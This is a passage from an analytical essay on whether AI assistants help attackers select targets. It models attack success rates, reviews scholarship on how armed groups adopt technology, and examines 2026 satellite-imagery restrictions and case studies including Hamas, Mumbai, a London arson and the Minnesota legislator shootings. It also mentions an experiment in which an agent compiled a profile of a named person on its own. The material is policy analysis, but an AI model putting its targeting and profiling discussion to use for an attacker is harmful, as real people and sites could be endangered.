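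Gains also add up across attackers, but the total is large only if there are many of them. RMS counted 33 publicly known plots against the United States between September 2001 and the end of 2009. Raising the success rate of each from 8 to 13 percent would have produced one or two more successful attacks in eight years. Those attacks would be terrible for the victims, but the increase would be very hard to detect in statistics. The effect would be larger in a war with frequent attacks, or if easier planning persuaded more people to try. The case therefore depends on how many attackers use assistants, at how many stages they use them, and whether the police gain as much from AI as the attackers do.

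### Not having to know what to ask

A beginner using a chatbot has to think of the questions and may not know which ones matter, but an agent can choose them. In a letter asking Congress's audit office to study terrorist use of AI, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned that agents could plan, adapt and carry out tasks over time with minimal human oversight. The committee also acknowledged that the challenges of countering such uses "are not well understood".

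Chen and colleagues' agent shows that part of this is already possible. After each round of searching, it assessed what was missing from a profile and decided what to look for next, with no expert to guide it. But the researchers had given it the person's name and employer, so the experiment tested only research on someone already chosen, which is a narrower task than deciding whom to choose. BBC Eye's journalists, who had a clear aim and knew their subject, still found that their system guessed more when they let it decide what came next. The agent argument depends on a system that can turn a vague aim into good questions and keep to that aim without an expert watching.

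Fishman would not be reassured if attackers have so far made little use of agents. In 2007 Fishman and colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media, and three years later it was adopting social media in earnest. Broekaert and Clarke note that analysts also warned that extremists would exploit virtual and augmented reality, but few did, even after the equipment became cheaper. Assistants seem closer to social media in one important respect, since people already have them on their phones and need no new equipment.

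## The case that AI assistants add little

In their brief for CSIS, Byman and Subrahmanian accept that attackers will use AI to research targets, translate and analyse public material, but they expect the change in planning to be "evolutionary rather than transformational". They point out that much of the information is already online, and that AI mainly organises it faster and tailors it to the person asking. They predict "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", not a wave of sophisticated attacks.

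A 2026 assessment in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, similarly concludes that language models can make some terrorist activities quicker, easier and larger in scale, but that there is little evidence so far that they change the nature of terrorism.

These forecasts rest mostly on what researchers know about how armed groups learn and which technologies they take up.

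### The price of failure

Byman and Subrahmanian argue that most armed groups are conservative because they may lose members, hiding places and supporters if a new method fails. They prefer cheap, dependable methods, and guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Even testing a new method is risky, because it gives the authorities more to notice.

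*Aptitude for Destruction*, a 2005 RAND study by Brian Jackson and colleagues, examines how five violent movements learned and gives examples of their failures. Early in its campaign, the Provisional IRA lost more members to its own bombs than to the British Army. Jemaah Islamiyah, a South-East Asian jihadist group, used 38 bombs on Christmas Eve in 2000, and almost half did not go off.

Groups also face pressure to innovate. Broekaert and Clarke cite research suggesting that groups that never innovate lose recruits and resources, or become irrelevant as the authorities catch up with them. A group that is conservative about its tools can still do something unprecedented. Byman and Subrahmanian note that the September 11 attacks combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism.

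This evidence is better for judging weapons than research. A group can attack a newly chosen target with an old weapon, so the 80 percent figure is not evidence of how groups pick targets. Asking an assistant a question also risks much less than building a weapon, because a user who recognises a bad answer can discard it. The consequences of failure are a good reason to expect few AI-designed weapons, but a weaker reason to expect attackers not to use AI for research.

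### Skills that need practice

The IRA's mortar project shows why instructions are not enough. The group reportedly took the plans from military reference books, but early shells landed far off course, and some of the weapons killed the members using them. The group became good at making and using mortars only after repeated redesign and a lot of practice. Jackson and colleagues conclude that most activities need tacit as well as explicit knowledge, and that a learner often has to get the tacit knowledge from an expert face to face.

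Broekaert and Clarke describe how the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. Their deaths would have mattered less if manuals had been enough to build the bombs well.

Michael Kenney, who studies how militants learn, spent five months on fieldwork in Britain and Spain. His *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010) distinguishes explicit knowledge, or techne, from practical knowledge, or métis. Education is no substitute for métis. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 lacked skills that the petty criminals who bombed London's transport in 2005 had.

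Métis is also local. Al-Qaeda first chose two veteran fighters as pilots for the September 11 attacks, but they struggled even to rent a flat in California, let alone to learn English and train as pilots. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years. People now routinely ask assistants about renting a flat or learning a language, so some of what Kenney counted as practical knowledge has become easier to get online.

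Target selection needs both explicit and tacit knowledge. RAND classes blueprints of attractive targets as explicit knowledge, which passes easily between groups, but treats the intuition needed to plan an operation well as tacit. Kenney says people learn skills such as surveying a target only by doing them, and that practising exposes them to the police. If both are right, an AI assistant should help much more with compiling a list of targets than with judging whether an attack on any of them would work.

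Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, concluded that the internet was not particularly useful for spreading practical knowledge, and thought this was a likely reason al-Qaeda had used it so little for training. That conclusion carries somewhat less weight today because an assistant, unlike a manual, can answer follow-up questions. Byman and Subrahmanian acknowledge that AI can suggest ideas and give advice as a user runs into problems. But the user still has to describe the problem, and a beginner may not notice a mistake that an instructor in the same room would have corrected at once.

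### Cheap, simple and proven

Audrey Kurth Cronin's lethal empowerment theory tries to explain which technologies violent groups adopt. As Broekaert and Clarke summarise it, these technologies are typically cheap, simple to use, portable, easy to hide, available off the shelf and part of a cluster of new technologies that reinforce one another. Byman and Subrahmanian add that groups usually adopt things that are already widespread or that states and businesses have proved. Sceptics about AI can cite both observations to argue that such groups would use assistants for ordinary chores and leave more ambitious systems alone.

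In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, Cronin (2020) compares today's digital tools with dynamite, a commercial invention that individuals could buy cheaply and that set off the first global wave of modern terrorism. Such tools let private individuals do what once took a trained army, "not at the same level of competency, but good enough to kill". An assistant on a phone meets nearly every condition in Cronin's theory, which therefore predicts that attackers will use assistants. It doesn't predict how much better they will do, because that depends on what they could already do without one.

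Broekaert and Clarke think it almost certain that more Islamic State supporters will ask ordinary chatbots for advice on planning attacks, including choosing targets. But they expect this to have only a moderate effect on the severity of likely attacks.

They expect a larger effect on the worst cases. These include what they call grey swans, which are shocking but foreseeable events such as a mass-casualty attack with biological weapons or a large swarm of attack drones. Such attacks depend far more on weapons than on knowing where to strike, so this part of the forecast gives little support to the fear that AI assistants will help attackers choose targets.

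### When better target research matters

Multiplying the chances of independent stages, as in the earlier examples, makes the sceptical argument precise. Let s be the chance that an attacker researches the target well enough, and r the chance that everything else goes right. Then

chance of success = s × r.

An assistant that raises s to s′ adds (s′ − s) × r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inexperienced attacker has a 50 percent chance of obtaining the means, a 60 percent chance of avoiding detection and a 40 percent chance of carrying the attack out. Then r is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12 percent. The table shows how much a perfect assistant, which makes good target research certain, would add from different starting points.

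| Chance of good target research without AI | Success without AI | Success with a perfect assistant | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11.4% | 12% | 6 |
| 70% | 8.4% | 12% | 36 |
| 40% | 4.8% | 12% | 72 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 12% | 108 |

An attacker who starts at 95 percent gains almost nothing, however good the assistant is. Raising the chance of carrying the attack out from 40 to 45 percent would help more, lifting the overall chance of success to 12.8 percent. An attacker who starts at 10 percent becomes ten times as likely to succeed. The sceptical case therefore holds only if most attackers start near the top of the table.

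In *Terrorism, counterterrorism, and the Internet*, Mueller and Stewart (2015) examined 61 cases of Islamist extremist terrorism aimed at the United States after September 11. They found that the internet could be useful for learning about possible targets, but that the plotters "scarcely needed it to select targets". Many seem to have chosen targets almost at random or picked somewhere close to home. One group's list of targets included places that did not exist.

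The study covers one country and one ideology, and it leaves out plots that the authorities disrupted too early to bring terrorism charges. People who cannot research an unfamiliar target may also settle for a familiar one, which makes it look as though they never needed research. An assistant might add nothing to the attacks they would have made anyway, but lead some of them to try something else. Those attempts would start lower in the table and would probably be more elaborate, and START found that plots with more preparation failed more often.

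The table also assumes that everything else usually goes wrong. Suppose instead that an experienced group has a 60 percent chance of getting everything else right. Perfect target research then adds 30 successes per 1,000 attempts if the group already gets its research right 95 percent of the time, and 360 if it does so 40 percent of the time. In absolute terms, the most dangerous beneficiary is a group good at everything except target research. This counts against the claim that the weakest attackers gain the most. The result is reassuring only if such groups are rare, which they may well be, since all five movements in RAND's study put considerable effort into gathering intelligence.

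The stages are also not always independent. RAND's researchers write that the quality of a group's intelligence can decide whether an operation succeeds, because it affects when and how to attack as well as where. Suppose perfect research also raised the inexperienced attacker's chance of carrying out the attack from 40 to 50 percent. If the research stage started at 95 percent, the overall chance of success would rise from 11.4 to 15 percent, instead of to 12. That is an increase of nearly a third, compared with about 5 percent in the simple model.

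### Modest gains and old habits

Byman and Subrahmanian write that small improvements still matter where lone attackers are already a serious danger or a capable group already attacks often. Even the smallest gain in the table can lead to more deaths if there are enough attempts. In a country with five plots a year, six extra successes per 1,000 attempts would mean one more successful attack about every 33 years. In a war with 2,000 attempts a year, it would mean 12 more every year, or 60 if the attackers were as competent as the experienced group.

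The opinion article *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026) argues that the American government and AI companies may worry so much about engineered plagues and nuclear bombs that they miss the simpler ways terrorists are more likely to use AI. Someone can be right to doubt the catastrophic scenarios and still underestimate these simpler uses.

Sceptics can answer that the authorities have AI too. Byman and Subrahmanian expect it to help governments connect scattered records, notice suspicious purchases and sift far more online material than human analysts could. That might cancel out a small gain for attackers. But because terrorism is so rare, such systems can also easily cast suspicion on innocent people.

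A harder objection for sceptics is that past caution may not be a good guide to how people use a tool that needs no training. Much of that caution comes from the cost of experiments, while typing a question is almost free, although it may leave a record with the company that runs the assistant. A group's leaders don't have to approve, either. Broekaert and Clarke write that Islamic State innovations often begin with fighters or supporters and that official propaganda endorses them later, as one branch has already done with AI. Cronin, in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, agrees that most attacks still rely on familiar weapons, but found that the past twenty years of terrorist innovation "shone little light" on what will come next.

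Someone who expects attackers to use assistants as an intelligence agency would, and sees nobody doing so, could wrongly conclude that assistants make no difference. Analysts have made this mistake before, with drones. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, whom Broekaert and Clarke quote, admits he dismissed early concerns about them. Many analysts imagined terrorists flying large military drones, which American aircraft would easily shoot down, but the Islamic State adapted small ones instead.

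Broekaert and Clarke describe technology adoption as a curve with four phases: clumsy experiments, gradual refinement, a breakthrough, and then a contest with the authorities. Little visible benefit is to be expected in the first phase, but also if assistants never help much, so the history of adoption cannot show which is happening now.

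## The case for keeping satellite imagery and public data open

A government that fears attackers will use public material to choose targets might restrict access to it. Opponents argue that the harm from lost accountability would outweigh the benefit of preventing attacks. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), a New York Times opinion video, makes this argument about satellite images. Ollie Ballinger, who uses such images to monitor conflicts, points to what they have exposed, including destruction in Gaza, mass graves in Ukraine and internment camps in China.

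A restriction prevents an attack only if the attacker would have relied on the withheld images and cannot get similar ones elsewhere. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of 100 planned attacks depend on recent commercial images, and that in 18 of those 20 cases the attackers could buy them from another country. The restriction would then prevent two attacks, or 20 if no other country sold such images. Reporters would lose access to the withheld images in either case.

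The 2026 Iran war is a rare test of the argument, because American companies withheld images of a whole region for months. But the companies were worried about attacks by Iran, a state, so evidence from the war applies less well to lone attackers and armed groups.

### From four days to indefinitely

Planet's satellites can photograph most of the world's land once a day, and its customers can usually see an image within hours. On 6 March, a week into the war, the company began holding back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours. Within days it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). It had consulted experts inside and outside government, but did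 not say whether the government had asked for the delay.

On 4 April the delay became indefinite and covered images going back to about 8 March. This time Planet told customers that the American government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images voluntarily. In its email, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), Planet said it expected the policy to last "through the end of the conflict". The company would still release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. It declined to give the size of the restricted area, but journalists with access to its portal found that the area seemed to include Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza, according to BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*.

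Vantor (formerly Maxar), the other big American supplier, had restricted images of American and allied bases for years. In wartime it may also limit who can order new images, or buy old ones, of places where allied forces are operating or an adversary is attacking. It says it makes these decisions itself. The American Bazaar's *Key Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs* (2026) reports that Vantor told Reuters the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the government had asked everyone. Perhaps officials were already satisfied with Vantor's existing limits.

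The companies also have a financial reason to agree. Some satellite operators get as much as 59 percent of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies, according to a Russian-language summary of a New York Times investigation (Рудич, 2026, *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*). Requests from such a large customer are hard to refuse, even if they are formally voluntary.

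### Shutter control

The government could have issued an order instead. Since 1992 every American satellite image company has needed a licence from NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency. The licence contains a provision called shutter control, which lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security. Columbia Journalism Review explains that such an order largely avoids the constitutional protection of the press because it applies to a satellite company, not a news publisher.

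No US administration has ever formally used shutter control, the power to restrict commercial satellite imaging. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. A 2020 revision narrowed shutter control and promised that any restriction would apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". It also acknowledged that foreign satellites could produce much of the same data.

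Those limits apparently don't apply to a voluntary request, so nobody has had to show that most of the Middle East is the smallest area necessary, or that an indefinite hold is the shortest period. Similar requests have been made before. Planet delayed images of Gaza by 30 days during the war that began there in 2023, and Ukraine announced a year later that it had agreed limits on images of its territory with companies it did not name. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs a humanitarian research laboratory at Yale, told Columbia Journalism Review that the Iran limits differ only in that the public knows about them. The Iran limits also cover a larger area for longer than any before them.

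### The restrictions since May

In June the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum that might have led to sanctions relief, but it lapsed in August, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). Access to satellite images may also have eased only briefly. On 5 July the trade publication SatNews reported in *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) that Planet had restored its Middle East archive after almost four months. Four days later Рудич described continuing restrictions, with gaps as far from Iran as California, Crete and South Sudan. Planet may have released old images while holding back new ones, but neither account establishes whether it did.

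*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), an article about the New York Times video, reports that by November the limits covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces are not officially stationed. The blackout was not total, since the article is illustrated with a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

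The restrictions were still in force on 2 December, when NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) relayed another New York Times report. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il describes as head of the American office for space commerce, said China could easily supply its own images of the same areas.

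### MizarVision

MizarVision, a Chinese company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, had published images of the region before the war began. It used AI to find and label aircraft, ships, radar and air defences in satellite images of American bases, and posted the results free on social media. Its software recognises objects in pictures and is not an AI assistant. The Chinese government owns 5.5 percent of the company, which says it wants to "democratize" this kind of intelligence.

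*US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026) gives the fullest account of the American accusation. In the week before the war, MizarVision published labelled images of one Saudi air base at least half a dozen times, most recently on 27 February. Less than 48 hours later, Iran struck the base and fatally wounded an American. A source in the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were monitoring the images and that the material would have helped them rank targets. A second American official confirmed that this was the classified assessment. The DIA source's main evidence was that Iran hit specific equipment MizarVision had identified, as well as the bases.

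This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because any military would want to hit aircraft and air defences. Iran's targets would therefore overlap with MizarVision's labels even if no Iranian officer had seen them. To show that the labels influenced targeting, one would need to compare how often Iran hit labelled equipment and similar equipment without labels. The DIA source offered no such comparison. The classified assessment may contain better evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

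*Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that other American officials and experts disagree about whether such products are a real threat. MizarVision boasts that it tracked the American build-up months before the capture of Venezuela's president, yet analysts say the operation surprised Beijing. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects that Chinese intelligence is under pressure and that the companies' posts are a way to look capable.

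Nobody outside MizarVision knows for certain where its images came from. Some appeared to come from Vantor and Airbus, a European supplier. Vantor says it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet says that MizarVision is not a client and that it checked the wartime images and found none from Planet's satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies these companies at the American Enterprise Institute, believes that MizarVision buys many images from China's own Jilin satellites. If so, an American blackout could not have stopped it from getting those images. China's foreign ministry said only that the images came from open channels and that publishing them was routine market practice.

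On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese companies. The U.S. Department of State's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) accuses The Earth Eye of providing satellite images to Iran, and Chang Guang, which operates the Jilin satellites, of collecting images to support Iranian requests. It accuses MizarVision only of publishing open-source images that detailed American military activity. China in Space's newsletter article *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* calls the accusations against MizarVision and Chang Guang vague and notes that both companies carried on in public as though nothing had happened.

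There is more evidence that Iran used other Chinese images. The Financial Times reported on leaked Iranian documents in which the Revolutionary Guards asked The Earth Eye to photograph places with a satellite they had gained access to in 2024. In August the U.S. Department of State accused an Iranian company, Dadenegar, of supporting military targeting partly with commercial Chinese images (*United States Implements Operation Economic Outcast with Sanctions Targeting Iran's Military Activities*, 2026). American officials have also said that Iran obtained Chinese images of a base in Jordan before and after a strike that killed three troops (i24NEWS, *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops*, 2026). None of this shows that MizarVision's labels changed what Iran attacked.

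All these accusations were about alleged help to a state, which had missiles, intelligence officers and its own sources of images. The State Department also made one claim about a non-state actor. It said Chang Guang had earlier supplied images to the Houthis, an armed movement that holds territory in Yemen, for targeting American forces. If that is true, an organised group got commercial images from a willing supplier, but the group had Iran's backing and the claim does not involve an AI assistant. Free labels would in principle help a small cell more than they helped Iran, because a cell has no image analysts of its own. But the labels were about military equipment, which small cells can seldom attack as a state can.

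### What investigators lost

The strike on the Iranian school happened on 28 February, before any of the delays began, so reporters saw images of the damage within days. Even Planet's 96-hour delay would have made them wait until 4 March, after Strick's 72-hour window for testing official accounts had closed.

The early images mattered because the official account was unreliable. President Trump denied that the United States was involved, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that open source was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen", as Storybench reports. By early April, many news organisations had reported that a military investigation found the United States responsible, according to an editor's note in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). This is the best example for the accountability argument because outsiders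 used public images to contest a denial that military investigators reportedly later rejected.

Other losses are harder to count because they are stories that reporters never wrote. Several reporters told Columbia Journalism Review that they would have covered damage to American equipment if they could have seen it. Bellingcat had used Planet's frequent images to follow ships that smuggled stolen grain and hid their positions, and Airwars had used the images to help identify the Israeli vehicles probably responsible for killing a Reuters journalist in Lebanon. Abdel-Ghani adds that the restrictions make it harder to monitor Iran's nuclear programme and to assess what refugees need.

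Some work continued with substitute images. The New York Times used images from the European Copernicus satellites to show how many towns Israel had destroyed in southern Lebanon, and Reuters used them to find a large oil spill. Reporters also bought sharper images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. But an image that shows a ruined street may not be sharp enough to show what kind of building stood there or which weapon hit it.

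If similar images are easy to get elsewhere, the restriction stops few attacks but also does little harm to investigators. The accountability argument therefore holds only if attackers have better substitutes than reporters do. That was true in this war, since Iran had its own images and Chinese suppliers, while reporters had to use blurrier pictures or trust those that Iran chose to publish. It might not be true of a lone attacker, who has no foreign government to supply images and may have less money than a newsroom, but lone attackers seldom need same-day satellite images.

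Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, worries that people with the power to act will believe a report of harm only if expensive satellite images support it. Making more images open would not help a bereaved family whose testimony is disregarded without them.

### Whether two weeks is enough

Lair's view that a two-week delay already deals with targeting depends on how quickly an image goes out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the vehicles at a site leave each day. After t days, the share that is still where the image shows it is

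0.8^t,

which is 41 percent after four days and about 4 percent after fourteen. An indefinite hold could protect only that last 4 percent. If a building has one chance in a thousand of moving or closing on any day, almost 99 percent of buildings will still be in use after two weeks, and older images show them anyway.

Armed forces can also move, which makes images go out of date faster. Hegseth, asked whether other countries were sharing intelligence with Iran, said the Pentagon was aware of it and "ultimately we move things around". According to Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026), the head of the US Space Force thinks commercial images have changed how the military must plan operations. A small charity or a politician's family cannot move around in the same way, but the risk to them does not usually come from satellite images.

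Lair's argument is incomplete because an attacker may also want to know whether an earlier strike worked. An image of a damaged radar stays useful until the radar is repaired, which can take much longer than two weeks. This is a serious reason for a longer hold, at least against an enemy that can strike the same place again. In this war, however, Iranian news agencies were publishing sharp images of the damage, so Iran could already see much of what the blackout withheld. There is also no public evidence that Iranian forces used any American company's images.

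Lair suspects that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who co-founded a non-profit satellite initiative, also doubts that the hold is only about protecting troops. The journalist Klippenstein published leaked Space Force guidance that told satellite operators not to write "Target destroyed" about Iranian strikes on American bases, and to describe a largely collapsed structure instead. The guidance fits their suspicion, but a military that wanted to deny Iran confirmation of its hits would give the same advice.

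### Controlling data and controlling assistants

Delaying publication works best for information that goes out of date quickly, and most public facts do not. A court record or a company's address is about as useful two weeks later as on the day it appeared. Other websites may have copied it by then, so withdrawing the original achieves little. An AI company can decline to help someone choose a target, however old the facts are.

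Satellite companies can also release less detailed images. Copernicus images are sharp enough to show oil spills and ruined towns but poor for telling one aircraft from another, so they keep much of their value to the public while losing some of their value to attackers. Text can seldom be made less detailed in this way. A newspaper can leave out a street number, but it cannot describe someone's job vaguely enough to be useless to attackers and still inform voters.

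The number of other suppliers matters just as much. Until the early 2010s, only states had frequent images that showed details about a metre across, according to Duveiller (2026). The National (2026) forecasts that companies and governments in Europe, Asia and the Middle East will help launch more than 1,000 additional Earth-observation satellites in the coming years. Greer's group hopes to launch a satellite from a country outside American control for journalists and aid workers. Each new supplier makes an American blackout less effective and gives customers a reason to leave American companies. AI companies have a similar problem with rival assistants and open-weight models.

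Withholding imagery also affects more people than limiting what AI assistants will do with it. When Planet withholds an image, reporters and aid workers lose access along with attackers, unless somebody persuades the company to make an exception. An assistant that declines a request leaves the image available to everyone, including the person who asked. Limits on assistants therefore do less harm to accountability, but a determined attacker who can read the image unaided can get around them more easily.

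## Whether armed groups lacked target information before AI

How much an AI assistant adds to target selection depends on what attackers could find out without it. U.S. federal agencies faced an early version of this question after the September 11, 2001, attacks, when they removed maps and other geographical data from their websites and from public libraries. They had to decide quickly what to remove, with little guidance on what an attacker might want.

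### RAND's search through federal maps

In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study for the government's mapping agency, RAND proposed three tests for deciding whether to restrict a dataset: whether it is useful for choosing a target or planning an attack; whether it is unique, meaning an attacker could not readily get the same information elsewhere; and, if it is both useful and unique, whether the gain in security would outweigh the loss to the public. A chart that shows a lighthouse fails the second test, since anyone on the coast can see the lighthouse. The third test required judgment, because nobody had thoroughly studied the value of public access.

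The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that published geographical data. From these they picked the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details about important sites, and looked for the same information in more than 300 sources outside the federal government.

Fewer than 6 percent of the datasets RAND examined (at most 37) looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 percent (at most six) were both useful and unique, and agencies had already withdrawn those from public view. None of the datasets was essential to an attack. These shares were probably even lower among all federal datasets, because RAND had deliberately picked ones that looked sensitive. The researchers still wrote that they could not conclude whether federal data gave attackers a special benefit.

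RAND also imagined attacks on many kinds of target and worked out what information each would require. Information for choosing and locating a target was abundant. Planning an assault could require current details of a site's layout and security, which were scarce in public sources. But attackers who can't learn enough about one site can go and look at it, attack it in a way that requires less knowledge, or pick another site. A lack of information may therefore protect a particular site without preventing an attack.

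### What has changed since 2004

RAND left the mosaic effect out of the study for lack of time. The 629 datasets make 197,506 possible pairs, and the study does not indicate how many of them would reveal anything new when combined.

Whether a dataset passes the uniqueness test also depends on how hard it is to find the same information elsewhere. As AI assistants make obscure public information easier to find, even fewer datasets are unique, and hiding any one of them achieves less.

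Far more material is also public now, including frequent commercial satellite images and free labelled ones like MizarVision's. RAND studied maps and data about places, but much of what has appeared since is about people. Some of it comes from people who post photographs of their workplaces on social media, and these sometimes show the kind of detail RAND found scarce.

### Hamas and Lashkar-e-Taiba

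Hamas used such posts to prepare its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Jerusalem Post reports that Hamas had followed nearly 100,000 Israeli soldiers on social media since 2018, and that their photographs and videos helped it build accurate models of military bases. An air force officer who had served at one base for years said that Hamas knew it better. An official Israeli inquiry into the battle at the Nahal Oz base concluded that Hamas had not needed any spies to plan its assault there.

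That conclusion needs some qualification because Hamas members also used false identities to befriend soldiers whose accounts were private and to join their chat groups. Information obtained this way is not open-source under the Berkeley Protocol's definition, and the people who obtained it were doing part of a spy's job. According to The Jerusalem Post, Hamas also had drones and human informants for its wider preparations.

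Hamas researched civilian communities too. The Irish Times' *Word of mouth, a sudden dawning, and a deadly Hamas attack* (2023) reports that its written orders gave each unit a separate objective, such as a base, road, town or kibbutz, and often came with maps. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli intel lapses* cites a television report that Hamas had collected documents and sensitive information for years and hacked surveillance cameras across southern Israel. Public material was therefore only one of several sources Hamas had on the border villages.

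Hamas did not lack information by 2023, but gathering it had taken five years and a large staff. As many as 2,500 people worked in its intelligence system, one for every forty soldiers it followed. Israel Hayom's *Jaw-dropping findings* (2024) gives a figure of 2,100 for the military intelligence department and reports that its equipment and know-how came from Iran and Hezbollah.

The attack also required a large force and surprise. Some 215 fighters led the assault on Nahal Oz alone, according to JNS's *Internal IDF probe*. Hamas nearly lost the surprise. Jones and Pinfold (2025) recount in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's attack plan almost a year earlier and dismissed it as aspirational. Senior officers also dismissed reports from young soldiers who had watched Hamas train near the border. If the plan or the reports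 had been believed, Hamas's accurate models might have been of very little use.

Hamas also compiled files on more than 2,000 Israeli soldiers, some of them several hundred pages long. According to L'Orient Today's *Information of over 2,000 Israeli soldiers compiled by Hamas leaked online*, an automated tool merged the soldiers' social media posts with data that hackers had apparently stolen from civilian organisations. Software was therefore already doing some of the aggregation that people now worry an AI assistant might do. It is unclear how useful the files were. One Israeli security source called them "not dangerous", while others thought someone could easily use them to target the soldiers.

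Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani jihadist group, combined public material with its own reconnaissance for the November 2008 attack on Mumbai, in which ten of its gunmen killed 166 people. Indian investigators said the gunmen had used online satellite images to learn their way around the city. David Headley, an American working for the group, admitted in a Chicago court in 2010 that he had made five long trips to Mumbai over about two years to film possible targets. During the attack, controllers in Pakistan directed the gunmen by telephone.

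The targets included famous hotels and the main railway station, so Lashkar-e-Taiba hardly needed the internet to think of them. The online images probably helped men who had never seen the city. But the group kept sending Headley back, so it evidently did not think images were enough.

### The London warehouse

In March 2024 a group of young men burned a warehouse in east London that sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage, according to the sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025). The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation by then under the Russian leadership's direct control, had commissioned the fire over the messaging service Telegram. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, organised it.

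Wagner's side chose the site because of its connection to Ukraine. The judge did not say how they learned of that connection or how long it took. The firms there had been sending goods to Ukraine since mid-2022, in large lorries that left once or twice a week, so the connection was probably not much of a secret.

The men who set the fire did almost no research. By the judge's account, Earl offered the job on the day of the fire to a contact, who recruited a friend without knowing what the warehouse was for. The friend received images of the location and made what the judge called a simple plan, "3 men and a car". Kappler's account of the fire includes satellite images, but the judge mentioned such images only in connection with a later plot, for which Earl offered them to a different recruit.

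People willing to carry out attacks seem to have been harder to find than targets. The day after the fire, Earl told a contact that a warehouse in the Czech Republic was available to burn for 35,000, but doubted that the contact had anyone able to do it. Earl's paymasters also criticised the clumsy way the London recruits had carried out the arson and apparently refused to pay the full fee.

The same messages show that, before the fire, Earl told online contacts he would pay well for intelligence. One of those contacts claimed to be serving in the British armed forces. Earl's Wagner contact asked him whether he could get access to bank accounts holding money for Ukraine. An assistant that works from public sources could not supply military secrets or access to a bank account.

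Earl's next targets were a shop and a restaurant in central London owned by a prominent Russian critic of President Putin. The owner's views and the addresses were public, yet Earl still commissioned someone to film the premises. The police arrested him before he could carry out the plan. As in Mumbai, the organisers knew whom or what they wanted to attack and paid someone to scout the sites in person.

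### The Minnesota legislators

Vance Boelter chose his targets without an organisation's help. On 14 June 2025 he shot four people at the homes of two Minnesota legislators, killing Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives, and her husband Mark. Investigators are confident that he acted alone, the Minnesota Star Tribune reports. He pleaded guilty to federal charges a year later, received two life sentences plus 40 years, and still faces a state prosecution.

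Boelter's notebooks listed dozens of state and federal officials, often with their home addresses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *After Two-Day Manhunt, Suspect Charged with Shooting Two Minnesota Lawmakers* (2025). The Record reports that the notebooks listed more than 45 officials and that data brokers, companies that compile personal information, publish such details online. Legislators' names are public in any democracy, but finding their home addresses took some effort.

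Boelter admitted spending months identifying and stalking officials, according to AP's *Man pleads guilty to killing a top Minnesota Democrat and her husband* (2026). The report does not say how long he spent on research and how long on watching people, so it gives no basis for estimating how much time an AI assistant would have saved. He also obtained firearms, a police disguise and a vehicle made to look like a police car.

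A better list would probably not have made the attack worse. Boelter had at least 44 names but visited only four homes that night, and he shot no one at two of them. Nobody answered the door at one, and an encounter with a police officer apparently frightened him away from the other. He had the right addresses but could not know who would be in or who else might turn up. He was also not waiting to finish his research. A prosecutor said at the sentencing that Boelter had brought the attack forward by two months because of protests planned for that day, according to MPR News' *Vance Boelter gets 2 life terms, no parole for Minnesota lawmaker shootings* (2026).

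This case is still the most worrying of the four for concerns about AI assistants. Boelter was one man with no known training in intelligence work, and he wanted to find particular people at home rather than a famous building. Compiling public facts was a real part of his preparation. He did it without any reported help from AI, but a less persistent person might not have managed without that help.

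### Who was held back

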